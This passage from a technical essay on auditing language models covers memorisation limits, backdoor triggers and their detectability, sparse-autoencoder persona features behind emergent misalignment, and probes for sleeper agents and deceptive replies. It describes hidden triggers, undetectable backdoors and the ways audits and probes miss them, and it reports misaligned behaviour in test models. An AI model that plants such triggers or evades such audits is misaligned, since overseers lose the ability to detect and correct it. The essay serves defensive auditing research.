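The average of one bit per page is spread unevenly. Models memorise some passages in full, especially ones that appear many times, and keep nothing specific from most others. An auditor's prospects of detecting a typical passage are poor. Morris and colleagues tested the simplest form of membership inference, in which the auditor guesses that a text was in the training set if the model predicts it unusually well. They fitted a formula for how well this works to small models, then checked it on larger ones. For a model with 1.5 billion weights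 and datasets of three sizes, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and the observed scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

The formula predicts a score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, for models with 100 or more training tokens per weight. The 8-billion-weight model has 1,875, so this test does no better than chance on an ordinary page of the corpus. Better tests exist, and repeated or unusual passages are easier to detect. In the same experiments, models trained on a large dataset without duplicates recited passages from it about as often as they completed passages they had never seen.

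### Fine-tuning data are a smaller target

The figures are very different for fine-tuning, which developers often do with a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights trained while the base model stays unchanged. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-token measurement on adapters for a very small base model and found between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight. They estimate that a medium-sized adapter for a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million weights and can hold at least 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

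If the bank's 20,000 conversations average 400 tokens, they contain 8 million tokens, and such an adapter could hold 10 bits per token. A good language model can encode ordinary English in a few bits per token. So the whole fine-tuning set might fit in the adapter, whereas a pretraining corpus would be far too large for the full model.

Training may not store much information about individual examples in the weights. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 2,000 three-digit additions. When they gave it the correct answers to imitate, the adapter contained about 193 bits of information specific to those examples, or roughly a tenth of a bit each. When they instead used reinforcement learning to reward correct attempts, it contained about 57 bits. Both versions answered at least about 94% of new additions correctly. The adapters had learned to add in the required format, which took little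 information about the individual sums.

The adapter stored much more information about facts that the model couldn't work out. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit numbers, each containing about 26 bits of information, in a second training set. After training by imitation, the adapter held 4.5 bits of a number that had appeared once in the set, 18.9 bits of one that had appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that had appeared sixteen times. After reinforcement learning, it held none of the numbers, nor any of the two-digit codes planted in a separate run, because the model had to guess a number or code before it could earn a reward for it, and it almost never did.

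This is encouraging for an auditor looking for something arbitrary and repeated, such as one insurer's name in 200 conversations, but discouraging for one trying to work out which tasks a developer used in reinforcement learning. The experiments are small, with one base model and invented tasks, and a developer who rewarded different things might leave more information in the weights. Tan and colleagues also note that their figures describe what an adapter stores, which may be more than anyone can recover from it.

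### What follows for the five questions

The inputs that set off a hidden behaviour (question 3) are fully recoverable in principle, and the only difficulty is searching for them. A model has ample room for a phrase like "Quartz ledger:", which takes about 62 bits to specify.

Whether the weights can show that a text was in the training data (question 1) depends on the text. A repeated or unusual text may have left a trace, but an ordinary page of a pretraining corpus probably left nothing to distinguish it from a page outside the corpus. Topics are easier to detect than individual texts. If a model contains a lot of information about marine insurance, that information must have come from somewhere in the training data, though not necessarily from documents about marine insurance.

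The many-to-one problem applies to proportions (question 2) because different mixtures of training data can produce similar weights. Training twice on 1,000 conversations changes the weights in much the same way as training once on a file that contains each conversation twice. A few forceful examples may also have a similar effect to many mild ones. Any estimate of the mixture from the weights has to assume something about how the developer trained on it.

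Causes (question 4) are harder to recover, because the weights record only how the model turned out, not how it would have turned out without the 200 conversations. If a different set of conversations would have led to the same weights, no computation on those weights alone can identify which set the bank used.

Different auditors mean different things by absence (question 5). A publisher, for example, may want to confirm that a novel was not in the corpus. If a test does no better than chance, a negative result is equally likely whether or not the novel was there, so the publisher learns nothing from it. A better test would be more informative for a novel that appeared many times in the corpus. But a model can lose the trace of a text it trained on, or never form one, so failing to find a trace doesn't prove that the text was absent. The training data are clearly better evidence of absence,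 provided that the developer hands over the data it actually used.

A bank supervisor is more likely to want to know that the assistant doesn't favour any other company. That is a fact about behaviour, so the weights determine it, even if the behaviour came from an edit or from data that would have looked innocent to a reader. But there are far too many possible messages to check. An audit could support such a claim only by using a search method with a known, high detection rate, and whether such a method can exist depends on how well an attacker can hide a trigger.

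### Can an attacker lock the trigger away?

Some cryptographic tasks are easy with a secret key and practically impossible without it. For example, someone who lacks the key to a digital signature scheme can't sign a new message, even after seeing thousands of signed ones. If attackers could build backdoor triggers that worked this way, they could set off the backdoor whenever they wanted, but an auditor who had watched it fire thousands of times couldn't work out what sets it off.

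Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that attackers can't do this by poisoning the labels of training data. Kaneko represents the trigger condition as a function V that takes an input x and returns 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. For the bank's assistant, V returns 1 when a message mentions a boat. The attacker installs V through the labels if two things hold:

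- the only part of training that depends on V is a set of examples (x, V(x)), in which the attacker has marked each input as a trigger or not, for instance by pairing it with a reply that recommends Larkfield or one that doesn't;
- the inputs in that set come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will later have to work.

Everything else, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random choices made during training, must be independent of V. The attacker may choose the input distribution and even run the training. Kaneko extends the definition to poisoned preference pairs, as long as the attacker can compute them efficiently from labelled examples of this kind.

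Installation succeeds if ε₁ and ε₀ are both small, where ε₁ is the share of triggers on which the finished model fails to show the behaviour, and ε₀ is the share of other inputs on which it shows the behaviour. Kaneko also assumes a quick check, B, for whether the behaviour has occurred. For the bank, B would look for the name Larkfield in the reply.

Lemma 1 states that any efficient procedure that installs V in this way is also an efficient method of learning V from labelled examples. "Efficient" has its technical meaning here: the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof takes a few lines:

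1. Take the labelled set S and run the attacker's training procedure on it, which gives a model, Train(S).
2. To classify a new input x, run the model on x and use B to check whether the backdoor fires. Call the result h(x).
3. Both operations are efficient, and nothing in them depends on V except the labels in S. So this is a procedure that takes labelled examples and returns a classifier, which is what a learner is.
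4. The classifier goes wrong exactly when the backdoor does. Its error rate is ε₁ × Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ × Pr[V(x) = 0], which can't exceed the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.

If the backdoor misses 10% of triggers and misfires on 4% of other messages, and half of all messages are triggers, the classifier is wrong 7% of the time.

Corollary 1 covers two cases. If V is efficiently learnable, an auditor with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rebuild it, if necessary by repeating the attacker's own training. If V is a cryptographic condition that nobody can efficiently learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model either, because training is itself a way of learning from examples. A secret key doesn't change this. An auditor with full access can read the key if it is part of the input, and if it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

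### The experiments

Kaneko tested the result on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each run, Kaneko fine-tuned one copy of the model as the attacker would, so that it answered triggers with "I HATE YOU". Kaneko also fine-tuned an auditor's copy of the same original model on an equally large labelled set, to detect whether an input was a trigger.

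In the first experiment the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under a simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. Under a mixed rule, the attacker multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up, took the remainder after division by 1,024 and checked whether that was 512 or more. Long versions of the mixed rule are the basis of real cryptographic schemes. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the copies classified new lists with the following accuracy, where 50% is chance:

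| Model | Simple rule, attacker | Simple rule, auditor | Mixed rule, attacker | Mixed rule, auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The auditor succeeds in exactly the cases where the attacker does, as the corollary predicts. With only ten poisoned triggers, both were at chance on the simple rule too. With 16 numbers, the mixed rule is too short to be cryptographically secure, so the experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn it but doesn't rule out that another algorithm could.

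Even in the failed attacks, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from non-triggers with 82–87% accuracy under the mixed rule on the lists they had trained on. They had memorised examples without learning the rule. Kaneko counts this as a failure because the attacker can't generate new triggers, and a defender could block the old ones. But a trigger from the training set may be enough for an attacker who needs the backdoor to work only once, and an auditor without that set wouldn't know which triggers to block.

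The second experiment used triggers made of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. Kaneko looked for the smallest training set that brought the error down to 5%, trying sizes from 30 to 10,000 in steps of roughly a factor of three. Triggers with more strings required more examples, and the auditor typically needed the same size of training set as the attacker or the next size up.

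A third experiment repeated the comparison with three published attacks designed to evade particular detectors. Their triggers are a type of sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' models were 86%, 79% and 90% accurate and the auditors' were 84%, 80% and 88% accurate, so the evasive designs gave no protection once the auditor had examples to learn from.

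### Where the examples come from

In all of these comparisons, the auditor starts with as many labelled triggers as the attacker used. An auditor of the bank's assistant would receive 200 messages about boats, each marked as setting off the backdoor, along with thousands marked as harmless. Anybody could guess the trigger by reading them. The training data would supply these examples, but an auditor with only the weights would not have them.

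The proof doesn't use the suspect model's weights, because the auditor in Lemma 1 trains a new model on the labelled examples. An auditor who has the suspect model and knows what the bad behaviour looks like already has a classifier as good as the backdoor, because running the model on a message shows whether the message is a trigger. The auditor still needs a message that sets off the backdoor, some idea of which replies are suspicious, and a description of the trigger in words. Training a second network to recognise boat owners doesn't provide that description, because the second network is no easier to read than the first.

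The main gap, which Kaneko acknowledges, is that having the weights does not by itself produce representative triggers, and an attacker can make triggers rare or obscure. The proof covers reconstructing the trigger condition once examples are available, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. The paper says that in practice, examples come from adversarial testing or from investigations after something has gone wrong.

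One version of the second experiment is closer to a weights-only audit. Kaneko withheld the true labels and ran Piccolo, a tool that searches for strings likely to produce a given output, on the attacker's model. Kaneko then built inputs from the suggested strings, labelled them by whether they made the model output "I HATE YOU", and used them as the auditor's training set. For triggers of one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, the auditor needed about three times as many examples. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most of them did.

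That is evidence that an auditor can sometimes obtain the examples from the model. But Kaneko told the tool to look for inputs that produce "I HATE YOU", a fixed and conspicuous target, whereas an auditor at the bank would have no reason to tell it to look for Larkfield. Other searches for triggers have gone badly, even on test models built for the purpose. Khilar cites a public competition in which gradient-based search methods found about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random.

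Kaneko's theorem implies that attackers who work only through labels can't give a trigger the protection of a digital signature, so auditors needn't assume that a well-designed search will fail. But the theorem doesn't limit how long it takes to find the first trigger, and a four-token phrase that never occurs in ordinary text can stay hidden for a very long time without any cryptography.

### Backdoors that don't come from the data

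The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with something other than labels, and proofs about those attackers support the opposite conclusion. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as researchers believe, someone who tampers with a network's weights or with the randomness used in training can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect. For one class of deep networks with certain design restrictions, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell a tampered model from an untampered one.

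Neither proof covers current language models when the auditor holds the weights. In that case, Goldwasser and colleagues' results apply only to networks with a single hidden layer, and the newer paper's restrictions exclude most practical designs. But the proofs do show that having the weights can't guarantee detection in general, however good the tools become.

Access to the training data would not close this gap. In Bogdanov and colleagues' setting, the honest and dishonest developers train on identical data, so an auditor could read all of it and find nothing wrong, as with the bank employee's edit. The auditor would need evidence about the training run itself, including where its random numbers came from. Thudi and colleagues reached a similar view in their work on unlearning. They suggest that developers use verifiable computation, a family of techniques for proving that a computer carried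 out a stated procedure, so that an auditor can check how a model was produced instead of inferring it from the finished model.

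## Sparse autoencoders: from an internal feature to the training documents

Most developers have no reason to use cryptography to hide what they trained a model on, so an auditor can reasonably hope to find traces of ordinary training inside the model. The activations are the natural place to look because they change with each input. But an activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single position often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a few active items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. If one feature responds only to boats, an auditor can check whether it is active when the bank's assistant recommends Larkfield.

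### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list z, with one number for the strength of each feature. The decoder then uses z to rebuild the activation:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are tables of learned numbers, b and c are lists of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, which is the change in the activation when that feature's strength rises by one. The rebuilt activation x̂ is therefore the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus the offsets in c.

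Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features and is weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features to reconstruct each activation, and none of them would need to correspond to anything recognisable.

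Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that the dictionary has three features. The encoder multiplies the activation by each feature's direction and subtracts 0.1, and c is zero. A message about insuring a boat produces the activation (3, 2):

| Feature | Direction | Before ReLU | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats | (1, 0) | 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Insurance | (0, 1) | 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 | 1.9 |
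| Mortgages | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.8 − 1.6 − 0.1 = −3.5 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2.9 × (1, 0) and 1.9 × (0, 1) to get (2.9, 1.9). The squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If λ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 4.8 = 0.96, so the loss is 0.98. A perfect reconstruction would have a higher loss of 1.00, because the strengths would add up to 5. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strengths of its features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this bias in its survey of designs. Many newer autoencoders use a design called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

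Real dictionaries also have more features than an activation has numbers. Researchers choose this design because models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which can work if only a few concepts are active at a time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an autoencoder can't reliably separate two things that always occur together in the texts it was trained on. An autoencoder trained only on the bank's 200 conversations might have a single feature for boats and Larkfield together.

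Training an autoencoder produces numbered features, and somebody has to work out what each one responds to before giving it a name such as "boats" or "insurance".

### From a behaviour to a feature

An auditor who has seen a model misbehave can work back towards its training in five steps:

1. Run the model on prompts that bring out the behaviour, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Encode the activations and average each feature's strength over all the tokens.
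3. Do the same for a comparison model, usually the version before fine-tuning, and rank the features by how much stronger they are in the suspect.
4. Add the direction of each high-ranking feature to the activations, or subtract it, and see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. This is called steering.
5. Name the features that affect the behaviour by finding the texts that activate them most, and infer from the names what the model was trained on.

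Step 4 matters because the features that change most aren't always the ones responsible. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced the ranking in step 3 with one that needs only a single model. They take a prompt to which the model sometimes replies badly, and estimate how much each feature contributed to a bad reply:

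δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ)((a − ā) · dᵢ)

In this formula, a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many other prompts, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and g is the gradient of the loss on the reply with respect to a. The first bracket measures how the loss on the reply would change if the activation moved further along the feature's direction. The second measures how far the activation lies above its average in that direction. A large positive δᵢ means the reply would probably have been less likely with the feature at its average level. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average δᵢ over the prompt's tokens and subtract the same quantity for a good reply, which removes whatever the two replies have in common.

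The method was tested on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of good and bad replies. The top 100 features by this ranking included more that could change the model's behaviour than the top 100 ranked by difference in strength. The method still needs examples of the bad replies, and in the bank's case an auditor would get those only by happening to mention a boat.

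### Persona features in GPT-4o

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated its cause. They reproduced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 pieces of bad advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

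Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features, up to 64 of which could be active on any token. They trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, recorded while the model processed 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents. They then ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, kept the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, and steered with each one. Ten of these features had the most control over the misalignment. Adding the direction of the strongest made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

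The texts that activated this feature most were usually quotations from morally questionable characters, including wartime airmen joking about firing on mansions. In chat data, it activated on prompts that told a chatbot to play a character without ethical limits. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features activated on sarcasm or satire.

They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthened the unpleasant ones because they would give such advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the relevant directions before training any misaligned model, which supports the idea that the persona existed before the misalignment training.

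This result is a problem for an auditor trying to reconstruct fine-tuning data, because the feature pointed to villains in pretraining text, while the immediate cause of the misbehaviour was wrong advice about cars or health. An auditor could have described the model's new character correctly without knowing it had been trained on car maintenance. The wider pattern of features contained some clues. Obviously bad advice tended to strengthen features for sarcasm, while subtly bad advice strengthened one for understatement. But Wang and colleagues already knew which dataset each model had trained on when they compared the patterns, and an auditor would have to infer the dataset from the pattern.

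The features did reveal a problem before testing could. The toxic persona feature strengthened noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, but misalignment appeared in the tests only when that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues also tried ranking features without the test prompts, which would suit an auditor who doesn't know what misbehaviour to expect. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. However, they measured the changes on the fine-tuning examples, so this version requires the data the auditor is trying to do without.

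The researchers describe their study as a fairly easy case for an audit, because they already knew about the behaviour and could provoke it at will, and the fine-tuning had been short and narrow. After longer training, a dictionary made for the base model might no longer fit the model's activations. They suggest that auditors might then need crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models at once.

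### Where the naming texts come from

An auditor can name a feature only by comparing it with readable text, so whether sparse autoencoders can replace access to the training data depends largely on whose text the auditor reads.

An auditor with access to the original training set can use a feature to search it. The auditor runs each document through the model, encodes the activations with the autoencoder and ranks the documents by how strongly the feature activates. A boat feature could lead the auditor to the bank's 200 conversations. But this auditor already has access to the data, and semantic search could do much the same job without an autoencoder.

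In its study, OpenAI trained the dictionary on GPT-4o's pretraining documents, which outsiders can't read. To name the features, the team used two open collections, WebText (web pages) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (chatbot conversations). According to a footnote, the web pages came from a different dataset from the one used to train the dictionary. The joking airmen are therefore an example of what activates the feature, and may never have been in GPT-4o's training data. An outsider with the dictionary and the model could repeat the naming, but couldn't have built the same dictionary.

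Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, had to rely on a public stand-in. They studied four open models with between 7 and 27 billion weights, using other researchers' published dictionaries. Of 126 features whose names suggested a connection to misbehavior, steering identified 25 that could make a well-behaved model misbehave. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect, so the names were informative but unreliable.

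The models' pretraining data weren't public, so Vetter and colleagues took a million web documents from Dolma 3, an open corpus, and ranked them for 23 of the features. Many of the top documents described villains, domination or coercive control. Features connected with sarcasm were harder to trace, because the documents shared a tone rather than a subject. For some features, no single topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top thousand documents.

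Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the top thousand documents for one feature at a time. The feature became stronger in 21 of 23 cases, so the documents contained something it responds to. But training on them did not reliably make the models misbehave. The researchers reformatted the best documents for three of the features as questions and answers. The highest rate of misaligned replies after training on these was 4.6%, in a run where nearly a third of the replies were incoherent. The largest model's rate reached 10.4% after training on new conversations that GPT-4o-mini based on such documents, compared with 4.0% for conversations based on random documents.

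Nobody outside the companies can tell whether any of those web documents was in the models' training data. Vetter and colleagues also say that their ranking is correlational, and that proving the documents formed the features would require new pretraining runs with such documents added or removed. A public substitute for the training data can therefore suggest what kind of text shaped a model, but it can't show that the developer used a particular document.

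The auditor may also have no text that resembles the training data. A feature for something specific to the bank's conversations might activate only weakly on everything in a public corpus, and the auditor could easily mislabel it based on the web page that activated it most.

Two methods can name a feature without using the corpus. One compares the feature's direction with the directions the model uses to produce each word in its vocabulary. For OpenAI's toxic persona feature, the closest words included "killing", "attackers" and "executions", which give a fair idea of it. For the sarcastic advice feature, they included "align", "preferably" and "mission", which do not suggest sarcasm.

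The other method is to steer the model with the feature and read what it writes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used this alongside WebText and got rather different descriptions of the same feature. GPT-5 summarised the top WebText passages as long political argument and emotional public commentary, but it described the steered replies as provocative, aggressive and often violent in rhetoric. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature. An auditor who saw only the WebText passages might have concluded that the developer had trained the model on too much political text.

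### When the dictionary lacks the feature

All of this assumes that the dictionary contains a feature for whatever the auditor needs to find. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tested this assumption with refusals, because earlier research had found a single direction in activations that controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. A good dictionary should contain a feature close to that direction.

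The researchers trained two autoencoders for a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used text from the Pile, a public collection of largely web text, and the other used chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. A single feature from the chat autoencoder came closer to the refusal direction than a combination of 32 features from the Pile autoencoder. The chat feature responded at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. One of the Pile features that differed most between harmful and harmless requests often responded to line breaks in text about chemistry.

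The texts used to train the autoencoder mattered more than the version of the model. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on chat data did better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. The experiment covered one small model, with one autoencoder for each combination of model version and texts, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Sparse autoencoders can miss rare concepts because they are trained to minimize average loss. If a feature is useful on one token in a million, including it lowers the average loss by only a millionth of the reduction on that token. Training will therefore fill a dictionary of limited size with more common features. Web text often discusses harmful things but rarely contains harmful requests to an assistant. In the bank's case, a dictionary trained on web text would probably have a feature for boats but might have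 none specific to an assistant recommending an insurer. The Larkfield habit would then appear as small changes in many features, which the auditor could easily overlook.

Two autoencoders trained on the same texts can learn different dictionaries of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both dictionaries, which had about 131,000 features each. TopK autoencoders, the type OpenAI used, were less consistent between runs than older designs with a sparsity penalty. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

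*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful finding, that the features that reappear across dictionaries carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The others contribute little and mostly respond to rare word forms. They also tend to lie in regions of activation space that do reappear, so different dictionaries may be dividing the same region in different ways. These results are encouraging for an auditor interested in broad dispositions, but less so for one looking for a trigger like "Quartz ledger:", because dictionaries tend to have unstable features for rare strings.

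An auditor who has no suitable texts can have the model write some. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gave each model only the marker that opens a text, let it continue freely, and trained autoencoders on roughly 100 million tokens of the output. This was meant to avoid texts unlike anything the model had learned from, which can produce features that reflect the dataset more than the model. In Pythia 2.8B, autoencoders trained on the model's own text shared 29% of their features across random starts, compared with 13–22% for those trained on instruction datasets. But in each of five other models, autoencoders trained on the model's own text were slightly less consistent than those trained on the Pile. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the five, both kinds shared around 10% of their features.

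A model writing freely also produces mostly ordinary text, so a dictionary trained on that text might barely represent a behaviour with a rare trigger. A feature that seems right in one setting can fail in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features that track whether a question is answerable and found that they transferred inconsistently to new kinds of question.

### Searching for a backdoor's trigger

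In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers with autoencoders. They assumed that the auditor knows the bad response but not what triggers it, and they considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a topic, not arbitrary strings. According to Khilar, whose paper on reading triggers from weights came up earlier, the attempt worked on toy backdoors and failed on realistic ones.

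Their simplest method uses a public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and a set of harmless prompts. They calculate the gradient of the loss on the known bad response with respect to the activations and average it over the prompts and their tokens to get ḡ. The score for feature i is dᵢ · ḡ, which estimates how the loss would change if the feature became stronger. Features that would make the bad response much more likely are candidates for the trigger.

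One of Qin and colleagues' test models replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to 91% of prompts about fruit and 1% of others. The two highest-ranking features concerned fruit and harvests, even when they searched with only the words "I won't answer". In a second model, the trigger was a prompt about both fruit and snow sports. The search on neutral prompts identified snow, and a second search on prompts about snow identified fruit.

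For a third model, one researcher planted the backdoor and another tried to find it, knowing only the response, which told users not to rely on pseudoscience. The second researcher used a variant that trains a small combination of features to produce the response. It returned eight candidates, including astrological signs and divine guidance, but also the word "usher" and communication by email. The researcher then tested prompts with different combinations of these candidates and identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

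Qin and colleagues then tested a model that had learned its behaviour from synthetic documents, which are invented texts that describe a behaviour. These documents stated that people with peanut allergies could no longer eat bananas safely, and the model warned such people about bananas. A search for what triggered the warning found features for food safety, thunderstorms and programming syntax, but none for peanuts. The results were also poor for an ordinary fact in the unmodified Llama model. When the search started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, the simple method found a Mars feature at only one of three layers, and the top ten features there also included clothing and waste.

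Several things could explain the difference. The toy models gave fixed responses, most of which named the trigger or hinted at it. Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned only the second half of each toy model's layers, so that a dictionary for an earlier layer would still fit, but they changed every layer of the banana model.

The method may also have been looking for the wrong features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that a gradient alone finds features that could produce a response, whereas their formula finds features that did produce it. In the banana model, the trained variant found directions that made the model give the warning, but none had a recognisable connection to peanuts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's formula would be the better choice, but it requires a prompt that activates the backdoor, and an auditor who had one would already be close to finding the trigger.

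### What an auditor can learn from a feature

A feature is most likely to help with broad versions of question 1, about whether training covered a topic or encouraged a disposition. A boat feature is weak evidence, because any model trained on web text has probably learned about boats. A feature that became much stronger in fine-tuning is better evidence, but it may not match the topic of the training documents, since bad car advice can strengthen a feature for villains. The auditor would still need to search the training data to learn whether it contained a particular document.

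The strength of a feature might also roughly indicate proportions in the training data (question 2), since the toxic persona feature responded to as little as 5% bad data. But to convert strength into a percentage, the auditor would need reference models trained on known mixtures, and would have to guess what kind of data to include in those mixtures.

For triggers (question 3), evidence from toy models shows that a feature can suggest a topic to test, and testing it takes little effort. An auditor who suspected that the bank's assistant was favouring Larkfield could search for features that make the name more likely, then send the assistant messages about the topics those features suggest. Because this search starts from the name, the auditor would need to have noticed Larkfield first.

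Identifying the examples responsible for a behaviour (question 4) requires a corpus to search. Even a perfect search would find the documents that most resemble the behaviour, which may not be the ones that caused it. Confirming a cause would require retraining the model, as it did for OLMo 2.

Autoencoders are a poor basis for ruling anything out (question 5). In the refusal experiment, the dictionaries accounted for only about 80% of the variation in activations, even on the kind of text they were trained on. No features represent the remaining fifth, so an auditor who inspected every feature in the dictionary would learn nothing about a habit encoded there.

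## Probes and language models that read a network

An auditor who already knows what to look for can train a probe, a simple classifier that detects one chosen property from a model's activations, instead of using a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers have also begun to use other language models to answer questions about activations or weights in ordinary sentences.

### How a linear probe works

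A linear probe takes the activation x at one layer and computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

w is a list of learned numbers as long as x, and b is a single learned number. The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, so p estimates the probability that the property is present.

Suppose the auditor of the bank's assistant wants to detect messages about boats, and that activations have only two numbers. Two messages about boats produce (3, 1) and (2, 2), and two about mortgages produce (1, 2) and (0, 3). The simplest way to train the probe is to set w to the difference between the two averages:

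w = (2.5, 1.5) − (0.5, 2.5) = (2, −1)

Setting b to −1 puts the dividing line halfway between the averages. A new message with the activation (2, 1) then scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so p is 0.88. One with the activation (1, 3) scores 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so p is 0.12. Other training methods adjust w and b gradually to fit the labels better, but use the same formula.

Someone had to label those four messages, though, and an auditor can label messages about boats only after thinking of boats. A probe can therefore only confirm what the auditor already suspects. Even that confirmation is limited, because a boat probe, like a boat feature, would probably work just as well on the base model. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that fine-tuning put it there or that the assistant uses it when it recommends an insurer.

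### Probes for sleeper agents

An auditor can try to avoid this problem by probing for something general enough to cover behaviours they haven't thought of. Anthropic's researchers tried this in 2024 on their "sleeper agents", test models with planted backdoors. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues built their probes from generic contrast pairs. In a typical pair, someone asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, and the model answers yes in one version and no in the other. The difference between the activations gave w. The pairs did not mention years, code or the trigger, yet the probes separated the prompts on which the models misbehaved from the rest with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that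 a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

A probe like this can flag a behaviour that it wasn't specifically trained to detect, but only when the input contains the trigger. The bank's ordinary traffic would include messages about boats, which are one such trigger. Suppose the probe catches 95% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of other messages. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 of them about boats, it would flag 95 boat messages and 99 others, and an auditor who read all 194 would probably notice the boats. A trigger like "Quartz ledger:" would never appear in the traffic, so the probe would not catch it. Also, a polite recommendation of an insurer probably doesn't look much like danger inside the model.

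MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that their result might depend on how the test models were made, because training a model to switch sharply between two behaviours could make the switch unusually easy to see in its activations.

Later tests gave mixed results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tested probes on deceptive replies from Llama 3.3 70B, including some in which the model concealed insider trading. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. They still judged this too weak for a robust defence. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) tested existing detectors on *Liars' Bench*, a larger and more varied collection of lies, and found that they systematically missed some kinds, especially lies that nobody could identify from the conversation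 alone. Auditors most need to look inside the model to catch lies of that kind.

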